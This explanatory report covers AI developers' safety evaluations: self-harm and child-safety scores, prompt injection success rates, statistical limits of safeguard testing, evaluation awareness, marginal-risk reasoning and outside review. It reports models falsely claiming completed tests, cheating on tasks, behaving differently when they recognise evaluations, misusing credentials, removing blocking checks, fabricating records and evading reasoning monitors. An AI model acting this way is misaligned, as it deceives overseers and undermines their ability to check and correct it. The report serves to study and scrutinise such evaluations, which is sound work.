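These results cannot be compared directly. Anthropic counts the share of work that Claude leads, while OpenAI describes the length and kind of task its system can finish. Each company uses its own records and decides what counts as leading or completing a task. Some of this is unavoidable because, as Anthropic points out, public benchmarks can show what a model can do but not how much it speeds up work inside a company.

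METR recommended that Anthropic also report measures that might give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on different research inputs. These would be easier to compare between companies than staff opinions, but developers regard many of them as trade secrets. Anthropic plans to update its index regularly. Ghaffary reports that the company also plans to give outside evaluators working inside it access comparable to its employees'. The evaluators could then examine Anthropic's judgement of how much of any acceleration is due to AI, which is the judgement that matters most for its threshold.

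## Harms to individual users

Developers use system cards to report on chatbots that respond badly to suicidal users, a harm that no threshold in their safety frameworks covers. The cards also cover emotional reliance on a model, sexual exploitation of children, discrimination, privacy breaches, false statements made with confidence, and attacks that take over an agent through instructions hidden in a web page or file. Developers publish test scores for many of these harms, but they do not publish a score that would automatically stop a release.

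### Suicide and self-harm

Anthropic tests how Claude handles suicide and self-harm in two main ways. In the simpler test, the model answers a single message with no earlier conversation. In the other, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics, and a second Claude model plays that user over many messages. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. Anthropic acknowledges that these conversations are hard to judge because users' intentions are often ambiguous and the right response isn't always clear.

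Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 responded safely to 99.7% of single messages that suggested a risk, but did much worse in conversations.

| Model | Appropriate conversations through the API | Appropriate conversations on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 54% (±14) | Not available there |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) |
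| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% (±13) | Not available there |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (±9) | 82% (±8) |

Anthropic ran that test through the API, the interface that other companies use to build products on Claude, without a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every conversation). On claude.ai, its own chat service, Anthropic supplies a system prompt.

Judging by the margins of error, Anthropic seems to have run only about 50 conversations with Mythos 5. If the margins are 95% intervals, the 16-point drop from Mythos Preview could be due to chance, but the 20-point gap from Sonnet 4.6 probably isn't. Anthropic's experts also read the conversations and found Mythos 5 slightly weaker than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. It more often suggested substitute behaviours for self-harm, a practice that clinicians dispute, and it applied diagnoses that the user had not mentioned.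 Like Mythos Preview, it sometimes agreed that self-harm was an effective way to cope. It was better at responding to hopelessness, because it acknowledged the feeling without agreeing that nothing would change.

Anthropic rewrote the claude.ai instructions before releasing Fable 5, and the model did better on claude.ai than Opus 4.8. People who use the model through another company's product get that protection only if the company writes similar instructions. The new instructions had less effect on the model's tendency to endorse self-harm as a way to cope.

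These scores are comparable only within one system card. *Section 8*, hugobowne's summary of the April card for Mythos Preview, gives the model's score in self-harm conversations as 94%. In June the same model scored 70%. Anthropic attributes this drop, which is larger than the change between models, to routine updates to its tests.

Later cards give less reason for concern, but the comparisons are loose. In July, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5's behaviour in conversations as in line with Opus 4.8's, and in September it called Opus 5.5's mental health results comparable to Opus 5's. Scores can slowly fall over several releases even if each model is comparable to its predecessor. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi sees "noticeable slippage" in the November models on some of the general harmlessness measures. He isn't worried, because most scores remain very high and he suspects the model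 is often right where the grading rules mark it wrong.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that suspicions of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of both 5.2 models than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour with real users harder to predict.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

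OpenAI has published estimates from real conversations as well as test results. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of weekly users who show signs of three problems, and compares an October 2025 update of GPT-5 with the August version. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, a figure that Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, attributes to OpenAI's chief executive.

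| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Test score, August version | Test score, October version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

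Some people appear in more than one row, so the numbers can't be added together. For the test scores, an automated grader checked more than 1,000 conversations for each problem against OpenAI's own description of a good response. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go badly, so the scores don't mean that 9% of the 1.2 million people in the first row got a bad answer.

Clinicians also found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable replies than the older GPT-4o about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer about emotional reliance, which OpenAI defines as attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI's scores and the clinicians' counts can't be compared with Anthropic's results because each company wrote its own conversations and grading rules.

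Estimates of how many people show these signs are uncertain because the signs are rare. If 800,000 of the 800 million users were planning suicide, a detection system that found 90% of them but wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else would flag about 1.12 million people, more than a third of them by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough real cases, but it doesn't give the error rate.

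Even a perfect count wouldn't establish cause. Some of these people were probably suicidal before they opened ChatGPT and turned to it because it was free and available at night. The model may have made them worse, helped them or made no difference, and the 0.15% figure is consistent with all three. To find out, researchers would have to follow similar people with and without the chatbot, or compare users who happened to get an improved model earlier with those who got it later. A single week's figure also can't show a trend. Steven Adler, who had led safety projects at OpenAI, made that objection in the New York Times the day after the estimates came out.

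### Children, bias, privacy and falsehoods

Anthropic tests child safety the same way it tests self-harm, and the results show a similar gap between single messages and conversations. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave a harmless reply to every harmful request sent as a single message but behaved appropriately in only 89% of conversations. Fable 5 behaved appropriately in 96% of conversations on claude.ai, which is restricted to adults.

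In one test, a user asked for the warning signs of grooming, as a worried parent might. Mythos 5 recognised that an abuser could use the answer, but its only precaution was to add warnings. It also gave more specific examples of groomers' language than Mythos Preview had. In a few other cases, the summary of the model's reasoning displayed sensitive text that its final answer had withheld, which a test that graded only final answers would not detect.

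Anthropic tests for discrimination with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, an academic test separate from its test of political bias. A question might describe an older and a younger colleague on a software course and ask which of them struggled. If the text gives no clue, the right answer is "unknown". A second version adds the missing fact, which the model should use to answer. Mythos 5 answered 99.9% of the first kind of question correctly and 84.5% of the second, compared with 72.1% of the second for Opus 4.8.

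Nearly all of Mythos 5's errors on the second kind of question were refusals to draw a conclusion that the text supported. It wrongly picked the stereotyped person in 51 of nearly 30,000 cases, compared with 17 for Mythos Preview. This low rate is good evidence that the model doesn't apply crude stereotypes to short puzzles, but weak evidence about how it would rank job applicants, where nobody tells it that bias is at issue.

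Results on privacy are harder to find. Anthropic includes surveillance and unauthorised data collection in a set of 112 harmful computer tasks. Mythos 5, the newer model, refused 85.7% of the tasks, while Mythos Preview refused 93.75%. Mythos 5 sometimes agreed to compile information about individuals. Anthropic later reported that Opus 5.5 had got worse at handling conversations about tracking and surveillance.

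A model's false statements do harm mainly when users have no reason to check them. Anthropic tests whether a model invents facts or accepts a false premise in a question, and describes errors its models made while working for its staff. In one case, Mythos 5 claimed to have tested its work from end to end when it hadn't. An engineer can run the tests, but someone who asks about a medicine may have no comparable way to catch an error.

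### Instructions hidden from the user

In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in material that an agent will read. An email might contain invisible instructions to send the user's private messages to a stranger. The user has done nothing wrong and may never see the instructions. One web page with hidden instructions can affect every agent that visits it.

Anthropic measured this in 129 browser scenarios, using attacks by professional testers and ten attempts at each. The table gives the share of attacks that worked, out of those the model encountered.

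| Model, with extended reasoning | No added safeguards | Safeguards in use in June | Updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |

An attack that succeeds 6.5% of the time would take over about 65 of every 1,000 agents that read the page containing it. Anthropic developed the updated safeguards, which it planned to add to its products, in response to these results, so their perfect score may not hold against attacks it hasn't seen. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection would probably never be fully solved.

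### A reassuring headline

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed how Anthropic had presented these results. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists the declines on self-harm and prompt injection among several safety regressions. The researchers object that Anthropic reported them "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and consider this the clearest case of Anthropic presenting the model as better than the evidence showed.

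The criticism is only partly fair on self-harm. Anthropic's executive summary first calls the models similar to earlier ones in this area, but two sentences later it mentions the regressions and says that new instructions on claude.ai had largely dealt with them. It does not mention that Mythos 5 had failed in nearly half of the conversations.

The criticism is stronger on prompt injection. The summary highlights a record result on an outside benchmark, where attackers given 100 attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges later in the card that its models have been at or near the top of that benchmark for several releases. The summary omits the harder browser test, in which attacks on the unprotected Mythos 5 succeeded five times as often as attacks on Mythos Preview.

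Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and argues that the problem is industry-wide. It also credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI or Google in some respects. Singling out Anthropic would punish it for publishing enough detail for outsiders to find the problem.

### Many small harms against one large one

Frameworks cover sudden harm on a mass scale, so they leave out individual harms such as a suicide or a leaked inbox, which fall far below their severity threshold. One sensible argument for this is that a developer can observe individual harms after release and correct them. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it had made the model flatter its users. A developer couldn't withdraw a released pathogen in the same way. A policy for deciding when a company should stop development might also be less effective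 if it covered every way that a chatbot can fail.

But small harms add up. Suppose bad responses lead to one additional death for every 100,000 people who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. With 1.2 million such people, that would be 12 deaths a week, or 624 a year, about four times the 150 additional deaths in the earlier invented example of weapons uplift. Over five years, the toll would reach 3,120. That would meet the "thousands" threshold in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but it would not be a catastrophe under California's single-incident rule.

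The rate is invented, and the net effect could be harmful or beneficial. If good responses prevented deaths at the same rate, the two effects would cancel out. This uncertainty is a reason to study the question, since a tiny change in the behaviour of a service with hundreds of millions of users can do a great deal of good or harm. Harms to individual users are also connected, because a fault introduced by a model update reaches every user at about the same time.

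Developers could address this objection without putting suicide and bioweapons in the same framework. They could set a minimum score for conversations about self-harm and require senior approval to release a model that scores below it. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to explain why a score of 58% was acceptable for products that other companies built on Fable 5.

### Lawsuits and regulators

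Courts have put more pressure on developers over these harms than the frameworks have. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide. According to the Australian Psychological Society, the family alleges that ChatGPT guided him to take his own life. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

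Two months later OpenAI published its weekly estimates and reported over 95% reliability on a new test of long conversations. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models. OpenAI didn't attribute these changes to the lawsuit, but the new test covered the weakness the company had recently acknowledged.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a growing number of similar wrongful-death suits against companies including OpenAI and Google. The index now also grades how developers respond to major incidents. Its panel gave Anthropic the best mark for current harms, a B-, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D- and xAI an F. These grades also cover matters such as watermarking and military use, so they are only a rough guide to how well a company protects its users.

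Regulators have started to ask companies for the evidence. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and xAI, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. A month later California passed Senate Bill 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to publish their procedures for dealing with suicidal users. As signed, it also requires operators to report to the state each year from July 2027, including how many times they referred users to a crisis service.

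A count of referrals, like OpenAI's counts of election refusals, leaves out the failures. The share of conversations that went wrong would be more useful, and developers already calculate it in their tests. They may be reluctant to publish more such figures while they are being sued, because future plaintiffs could use a regression disclosed in a system card as evidence.

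## What the developers' evidence can show

Every rating described so far depends on the same few inferences, whether the danger is a virus, a hacked network or a model that sabotages its developer. Each inference can fail for reasons that have little to do with the danger.

### Ruling out a threshold

A low score shows that a model is below a threshold only if the testers drew out its best performance, a process developers call elicitation. A model may do badly because it had too little time, poor software tools or training that made it refuse. Google DeepMind accepts that attackers may try much harder than its own testers to draw out a dangerous ability, so its tests need to be conservative. It is less worried about this for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than Google to speed up that work.

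A high score can overstate the risk. Most tests stand in for a harm that nobody can safely reproduce, and a model may pass the test without being able to cause the harm. In 2025, models beat virologists on written tests, but novices who used them still mostly failed in the laboratory.

In a hypothetical example, a developer estimates a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous, then runs one test. The table shows how much the result should change that estimate.

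| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good elicitation | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| Poor elicitation | 50% | 10% | 56% | 12% |
| Too easy | 99% | 95% | 21% | 5% |

If a model fails a test of dangerous capability, the result nearly rules out that the model is dangerous when elicitation is good, but leaves more than half of the original suspicion when elicitation is poor. Even on the best test, a model that passes has almost a one-in-three chance of being harmless.

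Developers often report that they "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold. This means their evidence is inconclusive, which could be because the model is close to the threshold or because the tests are poor. Outsiders can tell which only if they see the results. Treating such a model as if it had crossed the threshold is still sensible, since unnecessary safeguards usually do much less harm than a lack of necessary ones.

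### Safeguards that have not yet failed

A developer that attacks its own safeguards 1,000 times without success hasn't shown that they always hold. If each attempt independently has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. For large n, this bound is about 3/n.

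| Attempts, none successful | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Successes in a million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

If the true rate equaled the bound, an attacker who made as many attempts as the testers would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Attempts are rarely independent. Anthropic's updated safeguards stopped every attack on Mythos 5 in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. If all 1,290 attempts are counted separately, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.23%. But the ten attempts at a scenario may all fail for the same reason, and if each set of ten counts as one attempt, the bound rises to 2.3%.

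The calculation also assumes that attackers will behave like the testers. A determined attacker changes method after each refusal, and repeats or publishes whatever eventually works. Once a reliable jailbreak is public, the average success rate of earlier attempts no longer matters. The number of hours skilled people needed to find a jailbreak would be more useful, because it indicates how much effort an attack would take. Anthropic has a related goal of making its internal testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public reward programmes combined. If such a team found no jailbreaks, that would be stronger evidence than thousands of failed automated attempts.

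### Saturated tests and expert judgment

A test is saturated once nearly every new model passes it. This has happened to Anthropic's virology questions, most of its automated tests of research ability, and AISI's longest hacking tasks. Passing a saturated test adds little evidence. In the invented example, passing the easy test raises the suspicion only from 20% to 21%.

Harder tests take time to build and may not last, as AISI found with its Zero Energy network. An unexpectedly bad score on an old test can still be informative but is hard to interpret. thezvi notes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models did slightly worse than before on some biological tests, and worries that a model might be hiding its ability. The drop could equally be due to chance or a change in how the models write.

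As tests saturate, developers rely more on experts. Anthropic formalized this change in October 2024, when it stopped tying its thresholds to tests specified in advance and began requiring an argument that a model was far enough below the thresholds. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or exaggerate old ones, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

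That reasoning is sound, but it lets a company decide which evidence matters after it has seen the results. Experts can also share a mistaken assumption, in which case asking twelve of them is hardly better than asking one. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want developers to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, but a badly chosen number could also mislead. Mythos 5 scored below a virology threshold because its answers were shorter. It would be more practical for developers to write down in advance which expert opinions would count as crossing a threshold, and then publish the opinions in that form. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview's biology ratings in April 2026 but not for Mythos 5's in June.

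### Models that recognise a test

A model that realises it is being tested may behave differently than it would with a customer. Researchers call this realisation evaluation awareness. The best recent measurement found worse behaviour in tests than outside them, which is the opposite of what people usually fear.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in an OpenAI safety test with their behaviour in similar real situations, taken from anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. The test checks whether an agent respects warnings it comes across during a long task. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested.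 All six did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in the real cases.

Models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. Models that correctly guessed they should respect warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with only 22.8% for those that thought they should resist malicious instructions, presumably because the latter mistook a genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the instructions. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but its performance rose substantially when it was told the right purpose and fell substantially when it was told the wrong one.

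This experiment is good evidence that a model's guess about the purpose affects its behaviour. The size of the effect is less certain because the test cases only approximately matched real ones.

A model can also look safer because it recognises that it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Adding the sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covered a single environment. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a programming task that was not designed as a trap, so its nearly perfect record on many of the other traps may mainly show that it recognised them.

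Since the error can go in either direction, a developer can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin to every score. The problem is also growing. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within months. OpenAI found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. thezvi says GPT-6 Astra could already recognise tests without writing that down, so counts of evaluation awareness based on written reasoning may be too low.

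The opposite error, where a model mistakes a real situation for a test, could be more dangerous, as it may have been in Anthropic's break-ins.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) describes supplementing fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with adversarial audits, in which other AI agents search for failures. Infobae reports that the audits caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. Such an audit can show that a behaviour exists but not how common it is, because the auditor looks for the conditions most likely to produce it. Monitoring real use can measure how often a behaviour occurs, but only if the monitors recognise it.

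### Risk compared with rival models

Developers decide whether to release a model partly by comparing it with its rivals, so even a perfect measurement of its danger would not settle the decision. Google DeepMind uses this marginal-risk reasoning when it makes allowance for public models that are equally capable but poorly protected. There is a good case for this reasoning, because withholding a model does little to stop a criminal who can download an equivalent, but it deprives everyone else of the benefits.

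Anthropic argues more broadly that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic has therefore dropped its promise to bring its own risk down to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors do.

However, every developer can use the same argument. Suppose five companies offer equally dangerous models, and criminals with access to any of them would cause 100 deaths a year. Withdrawing one model would save nobody, because the other four would remain. Each company can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, and the reported risks add up to zero, even though the five companies together are responsible for 100 deaths a year.

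The comparison can also go out of date. An equivalent open model is a fairly stable baseline because its published weights stay available. But a rival may improve the safeguards on its closed model soon afterwards, and a company that released its own model because the rival's safeguards were weak would then have the less protected model. The company also has to judge the rival's safeguards from outside, when finding them weak would help justify its own release.

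Google's clause on other public models applies to releasing models at its misuse levels. Its corresponding list for automated AI research doesn't mention rival models, although Google may consider competitors' security when deciding how well to protect the weights. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own contribution is small. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The report must also compare competitors' models and describe what Anthropic did to encourage regulation.

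These conditions make the argument easier to examine, but they don't stop several companies from making it at once. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute warn of a "collective race to the bottom" and report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement. GovAI also worries that others will use Anthropic's change as an excuse, but thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow. Common rules would address the problem more directly, because they would also bind the competitors that each company cites.

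### Who checks the assessment

The people who decide whether a model is safe enough to sell usually work for the company that wants to sell it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a Risk Report. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the Future of Life Institute notes that the company's leadership can override it. The institute also notes that it is unclear who at Google could stop a release independently of executives.

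Readers outside the company also see less of the evidence, because Anthropic allows redactions for legal reasons, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Since July 2026 its policy has required it to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees must receive the full text, and Anthropic promises not to impose agreements that would discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. This is a real check on false statements, though these employees depend on the company for their jobs.

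Apart from reviews that the Trust requests, Anthropic has to obtain a full external review only of a significantly redacted Risk Report on a model past the automated-research threshold. The terms of such a review are demanding:

- The reviewing organisation can have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its success can't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.
- The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.
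- Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic has to withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days.
- They assess both the reasoning and the redactions, and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

Those terms are stronger than METR's in October, when Anthropic could have vetoed publication. But Anthropic has not judged any model to have crossed the threshold, so the compulsory version has not been tried, and the company calls the practice an experiment. Suitable reviewers may be hard to find, since most people who can test frontier models earn their living from a few developers. Anthropic also plans a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, but a company could pass that check with a careful, well-documented assessment that reached the wrong conclusion.

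California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but it doesn't require an independent audit. The EU's Code of Practice goes further and calls for signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test their models for systemic risks, with exceptions such as for models similar to ones already shown to be safe.

Outside testers can also work without a developer's permission once a model is public. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* describes a tracker from Gray Swan, a start-up that says it funds its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. In 25 scenarios that measured cheating on tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, compared with 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time on the unfinished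 benchmark that peralice and colleagues are building. Independence removes one source of bias, but results still depend heavily on which situations the testers choose.

### The AI Safety Index

The most systematic outside comparison is the AI Safety Index. For the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies until June 3, using 37 indicators in six areas. It relied mainly on public documents, plus a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the area grades.

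The table compares these grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, winter | Risk assessment, summer | Safety framework, winter | Safety framework, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | B | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D | D+ | D+ | C- |
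| xAI | F | D | D- | D+ | D |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- overall, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic's overall score fell only from 2.67 to 2.66, on a scale where a C+ is 2.3 and a B is 3.0, but its grade for risk assessment dropped two steps. Reviewers listed the lack of truly independent review among the general weaknesses. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers, and OpenAI disclosed that external testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

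Reviewers also complained that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model chosen for the index. Anthropic had published such a trial for Mythos Preview in April, so either the index covered a different Claude model or the trial was overlooked.

The index is better for comparing what companies disclose than for measuring danger. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are true. It also can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, and it often can't tell poor safety work from good work that was poorly publicized. A developer that discloses a problem may lose marks for the problem but gain them for transparency. Evidence collection ended before the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's August report, so the grades reflect neither.

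Some indicators measure cooperation or agreement with the institute, such as whether a company answered its survey or endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled. Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes open models, so indicators about monitoring users fit it less well. But a company that can't withdraw a model after release has more reason to test it beforehand, so the objection doesn't excuse having no safety framework.

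### Why self-reports still deserve some credit

Developers can study things that outsiders can't. Hsu and Arnesen needed records of real Codex sessions to discover that their safety test was misleading. Developers can also test versions of a model without trained refusals, observe a model during training, and count how often monitors interrupt agents. An independent body with access only to the public product would have better incentives, but its evidence would be much weaker.

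Some disclosures also hurt the company that makes them. OpenAI reported that its test and real use diverged, which gives readers a reason to doubt its other scores. According to thezvi, OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 reports that the model resisted jailbreaks less well, which the company then partly fixed, and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released to the public at that level. thezvi credits the company for admitting this rather than finding a reason not to. Anthropic revealed that its biological classifiers had been off for contractors for eleven months.

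A company has little reason to invent such failures, so readers can usually believe they happened. Any reassurance that comes with the admission, such as a claim that nobody exploited the gap, needs separate evidence because it serves the company's interests. Admitting one problem also doesn't prove that the company has disclosed all its problems, or even knows about them all, as Anthropic's overlooked break-ins showed.
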